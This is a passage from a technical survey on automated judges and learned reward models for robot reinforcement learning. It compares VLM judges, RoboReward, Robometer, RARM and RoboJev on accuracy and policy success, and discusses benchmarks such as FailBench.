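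On four Meta-World tasks, including nut assembly, the optimised instructions raised success rates by up to 40 per cent. When the task was to push a mug under a coffee machine, the results came close to those with the true reward. The true reward itself led to peak success rates of only about 60 to 80 per cent. Of the other methods tested, only the unoptimised judge and GVL had any success. RoboReward, a model trained to grade robot videos, had none. The judge gave one verdict at the end of each run in these comparisons, but one at every step in the first nut-assembly experiment, so the gain does not directly show how much optimisation would have improved the results of that experiment.

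A physical robot arm had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 runs, its success rate was 20 per cent higher with the optimised instruction than with the original, and matched the rate achieved with a hand-coded success test.

Many of the new instructions describe the scene more exactly. The one for nut assembly requires the grey nut to rest fully on the peg. Others contain criteria that have little to do with the task. The coffee-machine instruction requires a small green dot to be visible near the spout, and one instruction for closing a box requires the robot to have lifted the box off the table, although the task is only to put on the lid. These criteria fit the recordings, and policies trained with different instructions for the same task reached similar success rates. But a judge that relies on such details may fail when the scene changes, and Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge the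 risk of overfitting to a few demonstrations.

Policies did best when the unoptimised judge saw five evenly spaced frames and returned only a digit. Results were worse when it saw the full video or only the final frame, when it wrote an explanation, and when it was also given a demonstration. Using a VLM four times as large did not substantially improve the results.

### Judging imagined runs

A VLM can supply the reward in a learned world model, which generates video instead of tracking object positions. The world model adds another source of error, because the VLM may describe a generated video correctly even though the same actions would have had a different result in reality.

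Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, used GPT-4o as the judge in a world model. The policy, which had already learned from demonstrations, makes eight attempts from the same starting image. GPT-4o gives each attempt a 1 or a 0, and the training algorithm converts this to

advantage = (verdict − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight attempts get the same verdict, the algorithm discards the group.

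This calculation makes false positives most harmful when the policy rarely succeeds. If all eight attempts fail and the judge passes one by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354 = 2.5. Without the mistake, the group would have had no effect. If four of the other attempts succeed, the wrongly passed attempt gets an advantage of only 0.7.

Sharma and colleagues tested the policies on a physical robot, with 50 trials per task. The table gives success rates.

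| Task | Demonstrations only | Plus training in a conventional simulator | Plus training in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put eggplant in sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put eggplant in basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The judge was good enough to produce large gains on three tasks. However, the comparison with the conventional simulator doesn't isolate the judge's contribution, because the two environments differ in images, physics and training tasks as well as rewards. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) lists World-Gymnast as a work that mainly reports policy success. Other systems in its list, such as ProphRL, also report their judges' precision and recall.

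Quevedo and colleagues measured the combined error of a world model and its judge by running the same policy in the LIBERO simulator and in generated video. For a policy that had supplied some of the world model's training data, the estimated success rates on the four task sets were too low, at 69, 56, 28 and 16 per cent, compared with true rates of 91, 72, 56 and 47 per cent.

When the researchers added random noise to the policy's actions, the estimated success rates became much too high. At three increasing noise levels, the estimates were 50, 28 and 12 per cent, while the true rates were 9, 6 and 0 per cent. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the world model is more likely to generate a false success when the actions are unfamiliar. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which keeps trying new actions.

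The study doesn't show how much of this error came from the judge. It tested the judge against the simulator and the RT-1 labels on real and simulated recordings. It also reports accuracies of 65 to 83 per cent on generated videos for the version that saw only two frames, but doesn't explain how the researchers determined the true outcomes of those videos.

### Precision, recall and policy results

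*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the accuracy of a judge and the success of policies trained on its verdicts. The judge is Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning. It judges each video five times, and a run counts as a success only if at least four of the verdicts are positive.

The judge was tested on about 10,000 LIBERO simulator runs for each of four task sets. Precision is the share of runs judged successful that actually succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge recognised. The table compares Qwen3-VL with Robometer, whose training data included LIBERO, on two of the task sets.

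| Task set | Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (new objects) | Qwen3-VL | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Object (new objects) | Robometer | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Goal (new goals) | Qwen3-VL | 61.1% | 24.5% |
| Goal (new goals) | Robometer | 27.5% | 8.9% |

On the Goal set, nearly four in ten of the recordings that Qwen3-VL judged successful were failures, and it missed three quarters of the real successes. But it did well on the other two sets, Spatial (new arrangements) and Long (long sequences), where Robometer's performance dropped. These figures come from simulator recordings, so they don't measure how well either judge handles the distortions of generated video.

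Wang and colleagues then trained policies in three versions of the world model, each trained on a different amount of data from the new tasks. The table gives success rates in the real LIBERO simulator.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per task | 54.6 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 20.2 | 43.4 |
| Plus true reward, about 2,500 simulator runs | 68.8 | 78.8 | 65.2 | 22.4 | 58.8 |
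| Plus judge, world model new to the tasks | 65.8 | 47.2 | 60.2 | 35.8 | 52.3 |
| Plus judge, world model given 10 demonstrations | 73.2 | 60.2 | 58.4 | 36.6 | 57.1 |
| Plus judge, world model given 500 runs | 82.0 | 79.8 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 66.0 |

On the Object set, the judge was accurate, but the untrained world model produced poor video of the new objects and the policy hardly improved. Better video led to large gains in the policy's performance. When the world model was trained on 500 runs, policies trained on the judge's verdicts outperformed those trained on the true reward on every set except Goal. However, the policies in the world model also trained for more update steps, so this result doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are a better reward than the true one.

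Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains on the Goal set to the weak judge, but another of their results makes this less certain. In the world model that was new to the tasks, the policy trained with Robometer reached 61.8 per cent success on the Goal set and the one trained with Qwen3-VL reached 56.8 per cent, although Robometer had been far less accurate on the recordings. Precision and recall on simulator runs were therefore a poor guide to which judge would produce the better policy.

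The figure of 56.8 per cent comes from a test without the method's safeguard against invented successes. The safeguard replays the actions of every successful run in the world model with fresh random noise. If the judge marks the second video as a failure, the run does not affect the policy. The safeguard raised average success from 49.4 to 52.3 per cent in the world model that was new to the tasks, and from 54.5 to 57.1 per cent in the one given 10 demonstrations. The largest gains were on long tasks, where there is more time for errors to appear in the video. The safeguard detects successes that depend on chance in the video generation, but it misses any mistake that the judge makes on both videos, such as ignoring which object the robot picked up.

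A small classifier trained on the same ten demonstrations per task set was much worse than either general judge. Using it as the judge reduced average success from 43.4 to 31.7 per cent. On a physical arm, with Qwen3-VL as the judge and all reinforcement learning done in generated video, average success on four tasks rose from 50.0 to 71.7 per cent.

In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues give their VLM judge a rubric intended to keep the world model's errors from affecting the verdicts. *GigaWorld-1* pairs more than 324,000 simulated policy runs with real robot executions, so researchers can measure such errors directly by comparing a verdict on generated video with what the real robot did.

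## Reward models trained on robot videos

Several teams have further trained general vision-language models on recordings of robots, so that one model can score runs of many tasks. Such models can judge robots without training on any robot outcomes. The further training requires recordings of both successes and failures, and recordings of failures are scarce.

### Why failures are scarce

Open X-Embodiment pools about a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot from many laboratories. The recordings are demonstrations useful for teaching policies by imitation. Imitation needs good examples, so almost all the recordings show a robot succeeding at its task.

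A reward model trained only on successes can get every training example right without using the video, by always predicting success. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) came close to this in one experiment in *ROBOREWARD*. They trained a VLM with 4 billion parameters on successful demonstrations and about 7,300 runs, including failures, from RoboArena, a project in which people try out robot policies and score the results. The model then scored recordings of many robots on a scale of 1 to 5. Its scores were off by 1.45 points on average, up from 1.03 before this training.

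### Turning successes into failures

Suppose a video shows an arm putting a red cube in a tray. If the instruction changes to "put the blue cube in the tray", the same video shows a failure. If the video stops while the cube is in the air, it shows an unfinished attempt. If the last part plays backwards, the arm undoes its progress by taking the cube out of the tray and returning it to the table.

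RoboReward uses changed instructions and shortened videos. Some of the new instructions should earn the video partial credit, so Lee and colleagues have language models write them:

1. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second and describes the scene and the robot's actions.
2. It plans four instructions that the video satisfies to increasing degrees.
3. Qwen3, a small language model, writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4.
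4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and scores against the video, and the program rejects those that fail.

A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets partial credit for the instruction "place pepper in the shelf" because the robot moved the pepper, but none for "clean the pot on the stove." The process that assigns these scores is too slow to score runs during reinforcement learning, so its output is used to train a faster reward model.

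In all these manufactured failures, the robot's movements come from a competent demonstration, so none shows a gripper closing just beside a handle or letting a cube slip from its fingers. A simulator can produce such failures. For LIBERO, *Robometer* describes replaying demonstrations with random noise in the actions, so that the simulated arm actually fails.

### RoboReward's scores from 1 to 5

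RoboReward judges the state at the end of a run. The table gives its rubric, with illustrations from the cube task.

| Score | Meaning | Example for "put the cube in the tray" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal | The cube has not moved |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The cube is slightly nearer the tray |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The cube is beside the tray |
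| 4 | One minor requirement unmet | The cube is in the tray, but the gripper still holds it |
| 5 | All requirements met | The cube is in the tray and the gripper has let go |

Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment in Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They used the simulator's records to label runs as success or failure, as progress from 0 to 1, and as progress in five steps. They then trained a VLM on each kind of label and used its outputs to improve policies already trained on demonstrations.

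The training algorithm was DSRL, which later tests of other reward models also use. DSRL works with policies that produce an action by refining random noise. It leaves the policy unchanged and learns which starting noise leads to high reward.

On three tasks, policies trained with either kind of learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained with the true success signal, while policies trained with the learned success label did much worse. The true signal was also a yes-or-no label, so the format alone can't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that a useful progress score is easier to learn than a useful success label. One likely reason is that an error in a success label can give a failure the full reward, whereas a wrong progress score may be off by only one step. Lee and colleagues chose a five-step score over a continuous one because people can label the steps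 more consistently.

They also tested whether more accurate judges train better policies. Their measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted score − true score|

over N runs. The judges were versions of one model saved at different stages of training, plus the model before training. Across these judges and the three tasks, accuracy and policy success had a correlation of 0.83.

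This is good evidence that training a judge further on a task makes it more useful for that task, but weaker evidence that different judges can be compared by their MAE, which doesn't show the direction or size of individual errors. Suppose ten failed runs all deserve a 1. One judge gives four of them a 2, while another gives one of them a 5. Both have an MAE of 0.4, but only the second judge gives a failure full reward. Judges with lower balanced accuracy also sometimes trained better policies in Gumbsch and colleagues' experiments.

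### A benchmark of 22 models

The full RoboReward training set has 45,072 examples, including the RoboArena runs. Lee and colleagues used it to train the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. They compared these with 20 other models on 2,831 test examples whose task descriptions did not appear in the training set. A judge that always gave a score of 3 would have a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

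The table shows some of the results. Lower is better.

| Model | MAE, all data | MAE, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
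| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

Even the best model, RoboReward 8B, was unreliable on some robots. Its error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings but 1.39 on recordings of two arms unfolding a towel.

The test set probably favours GPT-5 mini, which was used to help write the altered instructions and to filter out examples it classified as wrongly scored. One person then checked each test example with GPT-5 mini's reasoning in view. This may explain why GPT-5 mini did better than the larger GPT-5. On RoboArena, where the people who ran the robots gave the scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

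RoboReward has a similar advantage, because the test set contains the same kinds of manufactured failure as its training set. Removing these failures from training raises the 4B model's overall error from 0.845 to 1.450, and removing only the shortened videos raises it to 1.075. On RoboArena, however, the error is 0.806 after training with all the manufactured failures and 0.797 after training with none. The experiment therefore shows that manufactured failures help a judge recognise other manufactured failures, but not that they help it recognise the mistakes policies really make.

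### Training a physical arm with RoboReward

Lee and colleagues also used RoboReward 8B to train policies on a physical arm for two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. Neither task was in the model's training data. The researchers compared RoboReward 8B with a person, who gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

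| Source of reward | Move monkey to towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the monkey task, the person's reward led to 15 successes, RoboReward's to 10 and Gemini's to 2. Chance could explain the gap between the person and RoboReward, but is less likely to explain the gap between RoboReward and Gemini.

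Gemini scored runs both too high and too low. It gave a 5 to a run in which the drawer stayed closed, a 2 to a run in which it opened, and a 5 to a run that ended with the monkey apparently still in the air above the towel. When the researchers asked Gemini to describe the closed-drawer video, its description included the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box, but the video doesn't clearly show either. The model seems to have filled in what usually happens in such a task.

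### Robometer's three outputs

RoboReward's training needs a score for every run. Demonstrations can be scored automatically by assuming that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. In a failed run, however, progress may rise and fall several times, and labelling every frame is expensive. *Robometer*, from March 2026, also learns from comparisons, so it can use a failed run without a score by learning only that the run is worse than a successful one.

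Robometer is a version of Qwen3-VL 4B with three outputs. In training, it receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It estimates progress and the probability of success at every frame of the first video, and the probability that the first video is better than the second. To score a run, it needs only that run's video.

The training loss is the sum of one term for each output:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

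- L_pref is the cross-entropy loss for the model's choice of the better video.
- L_prog compares the progress estimates with their targets. In a demonstration of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T, so the sixth of eight frames has a target of 0.75. The model spreads its estimate over ten intervals between 0 and 1, and the term is the cross-entropy between this spread and the target.
- L_succ is a cross-entropy for the success output, whose target is 0 before the task is complete and 1 afterwards. Completed frames are rare, so they get extra weight.

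A failed run without a score contributes only to L_pref. A video paired with the wrong instruction gets a progress target of 0 throughout and is ranked below a matching video. A video with a reversed part gets falling progress targets and is ranked below the forward version.

The targets are accurate only if a demonstration ends when the task is done, but operators often keep recording afterwards. The developers therefore watched ten recordings from each source and set a typical finishing point, usually 80 to 95 per cent of the way through. They used sources with very irregular endings only for comparisons.

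Robometer compares two videos by processing them together, so it can relate details in one to details in the other. The Bradley-Terry method scores each video separately, and Robometer was much worse at ranking runs when trained with the Bradley-Terry loss instead.

### A million training runs

Robometer's training set has 1,059,370 entries from 21 kinds of robot and from people. There are fewer separate recordings than entries, because the set can include several camera views of one run and counts the steps of a long task separately. One source's 34,098 recordings became 216,911 entries. About 80 per cent of the entries come from collections that are mainly demonstrations, and 13 per cent from collections that mix successes with real or simulated failures. The set also includes RoboReward's 45,072 examples.

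To test the model, the developers made new recordings of successful, poor and failed runs at three universities. They measured how well the final progress scores ranked runs of the same task with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives about 0. The table also shows the average difference between the final scores of successes and failures, on a scale of 0 to 1.

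| Version of Robometer | τ | Success score minus failure score |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only, no failed runs in training | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed runs | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full version | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full version without reversed videos | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Full version without changed instructions | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Full version without pairs of differing quality | 0.59 | 0.24 |

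The failures in this test were recorded rather than manufactured from successes, so the results are better evidence than RoboReward's experiment that training on manufactured failures helps. Reversed videos helped most. RoboReward 8B reached a τ of 0.47 on the same recordings. Part of Robometer's advantage comes from its method, since it reached a τ of 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data. With that training, its error on RoboReward's benchmark was 0.75, compared with 0.85 for RoboReward 4B.

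### Policies trained with Robometer

The developers first tested Robometer in LIBERO. They trained a version on four LIBERO task sets, then used its rewards to train policies on two tasks from a fifth, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies trained from scratch with these rewards needed a quarter to half as much experience as policies that received only the simulator's success signal. The developers chose tasks that policies could eventually learn from the success signal alone, so the test measured how quickly policies learned.

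They then used DSRL to improve a policy on a physical arm, which had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a crowded table. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, success had risen from 20 to 85 per cent with Robometer and to 55 per cent with RoboReward 4B. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer and stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

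*Robometer* attributes the difference mainly to RoboReward's false positives. During training on the bowl task, RoboReward correctly identified 6 successes and reported 45 false ones, often giving 5 out of 5 when the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer correctly identified 18 successes and reported no false ones. In the corn task, RoboReward often labeled runs as successes when the corn had landed near the pot.

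The reward rule made such errors harmful. Each step earned −1 plus the judge's progress score, which never exceeds 1, and a run ended as soon as the judge reported success. A policy could therefore avoid further losses by moving the wrong object. Even so, the policy trained with RoboReward improved considerably on the bowl task. The comparison used the smaller RoboReward model, which had ranked runs slightly better than the larger one in the developers' own test. The *CriticHack* experiments later tested both Robometer and RoboReward for wrong-object failures.

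Robometer can also choose between plans without further policy training. In one test, a learned world model generated six possible continuations at a time, and the robot carried out the one Robometer scored highest for progress. Success at putting an ice cream on a pink plate among plates of other colours rose from 20 to 70 per cent, though over only ten trials.

### Withholding doubtful rewards

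A progress model outputs a number even for situations unlike any in its training data, and that number may be far too high. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward in such cases. Its model compares a run with one successful demonstration of the task and rewards progress only when the match is strong enough.

RARM's comparison network trains on ordinary videos, without robot data or progress labels. It learns to give a high score to two five-frame clips from the same part of a video and a low score to clips from different parts or different videos. A clip played backwards also counts as a mismatch, so the network has to account for the direction of movement.

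For a new task, the program cuts the demonstration into overlapping clips. Clip j has a progress value π_j, which is its position in the demonstration from 0 to 1, and a threshold δ_j, which comes from comparing the demonstration's clips with each other. During training, the program finds the clip that best matches the robot's last few frames. If the match score is g, the progress estimate p_t is

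p_t = π_j if g ≥ δ_j and π_j > p_(t−1); otherwise p_t = p_(t−1)

The reward is 1 when p_t rises and 0 otherwise. The table applies this rule to an invented run of the cube task, with a threshold of 0.6 for every clip.

| What the arm does | Progress value of best match | Match score | Progress estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the cube | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Carries it towards the tray | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |
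| Drops it and moves on to the tray | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Returns and grasps the cube again | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Without the threshold, the empty gripper above the tray would have earned a reward. The rule that progress must exceed its previous highest value also prevents the policy from earning more by repeating the same movement.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single pair of cloth-folding attempts, one successful and one failed. With the threshold, the failure earned 0.50 times as much reward as the success. Without it, the failure earned 1.89 times as much. Using Robometer's estimates for the same pair, and the same rule of rewarding only new progress, the failure earned 0.88 times as much as the success.

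On nine simulated tasks from Meta-World and LIBERO, RARM had the best overall success rate of the reward models tested. Each policy also received the simulator's true success signal, so the experiment shows how well the models guide a policy towards success, but not whether the models can detect success. On the LIBERO tasks, the success rate was 96 per cent with RARM and 49 per cent with Robometer. When the researchers pushed the arm 20 centimetres off course during a run, the rates fell to 48 per cent with RARM and 24 per cent with Robometer.

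They also trained policies on a physical two-armed robot. The table shows the number of successes in 30 trials after 90 training runs.

| Task | Before training | Success label only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Robometer did worse than a simple success label when the robot had to pass an object between its arms, so an inaccurate reward at every step can do harm. RARM helped most in clothes folding, where complete successes were too rare for the success label to help much.

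RARM had the advantage of a demonstration, but its comparison network never receives the instruction, which Robometer works from. Training also varies the colours of clips at random to make the network less sensitive to lighting, and this might lead it to overlook a cube of the wrong colour. Yang and colleagues note that RARM may struggle with large changes of viewpoint, small differences in contact, and tasks that repeat the same movement.

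The teams that built RoboReward, Robometer and RARM ran all the tests behind these models' policy results, and each team found its own model the best of the automated judges it compared. Robometer did better than RoboReward in the Robometer team's test, and RARM did better than Robometer in the RARM team's. The newer models may be better, but each team also chose the tasks and decided how to run the other models, which may have favored its own.

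### A detector for success only

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, released a success detector with 27 billion parameters in October 2026. It receives the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. The model produces a number for each of the answers "true" and "false", z₁ and z₀, and apart from tiny corrections the probability of success is

P(success) = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₀/T))

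where T = 0.9 adjusts how confident the answers are. A verdict takes about a quarter of a second and costs about 0.02 US cents in computing time.

RoboJev was trained on 52,598 recordings, more than half of them from Robometer's collection. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled another 10,216 recordings made by hobbyists and other members of the public. Chen used only recordings on which both models were at least 90 per cent confident of the same answer, and discarded any on which Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed. This removes many random errors, but not mistakes that the models share.

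Chen also created examples of failure by shortening videos and changing instructions, and gave these examples a fixed weight of one half because some may be mislabeled. For example, a shortened video of a robot putting a cube in a tray may already show the cube in the tray.

On 268 runs of the SO-101, a low-cost arm that was also in the training data, RoboJev had a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent, compared with 88.1 per cent for the model it started from, given the same images. On the two of the eight tasks that were missing from the training data, the gain was smaller, from 91.3 to 92.5 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3 per cent with fewer images.

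The gain disappeared on 459 runs from laboratories and robots outside the robot training data. Balanced accuracy was 78.2 per cent for RoboJev and 79.4 per cent for the original model. The chance that a random success received a higher score than a random failure was 0.890 for RoboJev and 0.900 for the original. Robometer had lower balanced accuracy than RoboJev on the same two sets of runs.

Chen ran these tests alone and had looked at the test sets while developing the model. The human labeller could not tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of a further 200 public recordings, and Chen left those 65 out of the accuracy figures. RoboJev can supply a reward at the end of each run, but Chen has not yet measured how well policies learn from it.

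## How accurate automated judges are on recorded runs

Developers often test a judge on recordings that resemble its training data, and the results may not hold on other recordings. RoboJev's gain, for example, disappeared on recordings from other laboratories. Two benchmarks from late 2026, FailBench and RRM-Bench-1K, compare judges from many teams on the same recordings. The runs are already finished, so no policy is learning to exploit the judges' errors during these tests.

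### Success labels on 14 sources

FailBench contains 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with physical robots and two simulated. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the sources' success labels, which came from the simulator's success test in the two simulated sources. They inspected about a quarter of the recordings by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous. Of the 2,197 attempts, 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, such as when a peg stopped just short of its hole. Researchers staged the rest or constructed them from existing recordings.

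Each of 13 judges received the instruction and the recording and answered whether the attempt had succeeded. The table gives balanced accuracy for ten of them, averaged with equal weight for each source. The last column covers the hardest source, in which people steer an arm through assembly work on a test board.

| Judge | Type | All sources | Physical robots | Simulation | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
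| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | General | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | General | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward 8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robotics model | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
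| Qwen3-VL 2B | General | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC 7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense 3B | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The best of the 13 judges, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong on roughly one run in four. Its score ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across sources, so its score on one source is a poor guide to its score on another. The 13 judges don't include the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which beat RoboJev on two tasks in Chen's tests, might do better on these runs.

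### Simulated and physical robots

The simulated recordings were slightly easier than the physical ones, by about 1.3 points on average. The 13 judges ranked in almost the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

That agreement depends on averaging the two simulated sources. On one of them, with runs from Meta-World and LIBERO, Gemma scored 0.83, Gemini 0.82 and RoboReward 0.48, which is no better than guessing. On the other, SimplerEnv, RoboReward scored highest of the three at 0.73, followed by Gemini at 0.72 and Gemma at 0.69.

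The judges' average scores span almost the same range on physical robots (0.50 to 0.76) as in simulation (0.51 to 0.77). Individual scores vary more on the physical recordings, so Navasardyan and colleagues warn that simulation may hide differences between judges. But the larger variation is probably partly because the 11 physical sources behind these averages are more varied than the simulated ones.

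### Failure detectors compared with their base models

All five failure detectors scored lower than the general models they were built from. Navasardyan and colleagues gave each detector and its original model the same prompt and images.

| Failure detector | Balanced accuracy | Base model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | InternVL3 8B | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | 0.675 |
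| ViFailback 8B | 0.587 | Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC 7B | 0.514 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B Instruct | 0.555 |
| FailSense 3B | 0.503 | PaliGemma2 3B | 0.506 |

Guardian nearly ties with its base model only when two sources created by its developers are included. Without them, Guardian scores 0.596 and its base model scores 0.639. RoboReward had a lower error than its base model on its developers' benchmark, but in FailBench the two were level even on recordings from that benchmark. Further training on robot failures can therefore improve a judge on familiar recordings and make it worse on others.

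RoboFAC's developers had reported 80.6 per cent accuracy. In FailBench, the model called all 30 failures from RoboFAC's own recordings failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes, which gives a balanced accuracy of

½ × (30/30 + 2/30) = 0.53

The developers' test set contained 960 failures and 244 successes. With the same error rates, RoboFAC would be right on 81.1 per cent of that set, close to the published figure. A program that always answered "failure" would be right on 79.7 per cent.

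### Contact and ambiguous evidence

The judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. They did badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully inserted or the gripper had closed on anything. No judge scored above 0.60 on the assembly recordings in the main test, though Gemma reached 0.65 in a later test with the background blacked out. The visual evidence of contact often occupies only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. Four of the sources also recorded forces or sound, which might reveal contact more directly, but the judges received only images and text.

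Navasardyan and colleagues looked for causes in the written reasoning of Gemma, the strongest judge whose reasoning they could read. When the evidence was ambiguous, Gemma tended to answer "success". After one failed attempt at stacking, its reasoning ended, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In a third, one camera made some grapes appear to be inside the gripper, while two others showed them on the table. Gemma had all three views and still answered "success".

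These examples come from an informal reading of a small share of the errors, so they don't show how common the tendency is. They also come from one model, and RoboFAC and ViFailback had the opposite fault. Some further evidence comes from 30 scripted household tasks that all ended in failure. Gemini recognised only 12 of these failures in the main test and 17 in a later one.

More reasoning does not seem to reduce errors. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its judgment was wrong and 1,464 when its judgment was right, perhaps because Gemma wrote more about difficult recordings.

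### Voting and cropping

When all recordings were pooled, a majority vote of the three strongest judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single judge. On assembly, the vote's balanced accuracy was only 0.55. If three judges were each right on 75 per cent of runs and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on 84 per cent. The actual gain was smaller because the judges often erred on the same recordings. The vote also took three times as much computation as a single judge.

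Cropping the images also helped a little. Gemini first received four frames and the instruction, and marked a rectangle around the part of the scene it needed to judge the outcome. The program cropped the fixed cameras' images to that rectangle, and Gemini then judged the run as before. Its average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

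The gain was largest on SimplerEnv, at 10.7 points, where the important object is small and the view is wide. On the other simulated source the score fell by 2 points, and on assembly it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, while enlarging the crop worked less well. The benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather than from making the object larger.

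### What a score of 0.77 means early in training

A policy that is just starting to learn may succeed in only 5 per cent of its runs. Suppose that a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 is right on 77 per cent of successes and 77 per cent of failures. In 1,000 runs there are 50 successes, of which it passes 38.5 on average, and 950 failures, of which it passes 218.5. The share of rewarded runs that really succeeded is

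38.5 / (38.5 + 218.5) = 0.15

so about 85 per cent of the rewards go to failures.

The equal error rates are an assumption, because other combinations of error rates can give the same balanced accuracy. The table compares three invented judges, each with a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

| Judge | Successes passed | Failures rejected | Correct rewards when 5% of runs succeed | Correct rewards when 50% succeed |
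|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 94% | 60% | 11% | 70% |
| Equal error rates | 77% | 77% | 15% | 77% |
| Strict | 60% | 94% | 34% | 91% |

If Gemma's tendency to accept ambiguous runs is typical, the lenient row is closer to what a laboratory should expect. If 5 per cent of runs succeed and a judge passes 77 per cent of those, it can pass at most about one in 220 failed runs for 90 per cent of its rewards to be correct.

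### Rewards for behaviour that people reject

Even a run that achieves its goal may include unwanted behaviour, such as spilling or knocking things over. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which argues for collecting more recordings of bad robot behaviour, compared how three reward models and human evaluators judged such behaviour. The recordings came from RoboArena, whose evaluators score each run from 0 to 100.

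The models were GVL, which estimates progress from shuffled frames and here used GPT-5; ReWiND, which learns from successful demonstrations and altered versions of them; and Dopamine, a VLM trained to estimate progress. Tian and colleagues added up each model's rewards over a run and checked how often the totals put two runs of the same task in the same order as the human scores, where guessing would give 0.5.

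For picking up and placing objects, the three models agreed with the evaluators on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s when the robot had to pour something or turn an object to a new position, and to between 52 and 62 per cent when it had to use a tool. Some of this disagreement may come from adding up rewards, since a slow run can accumulate more reward than a fast one without being better.

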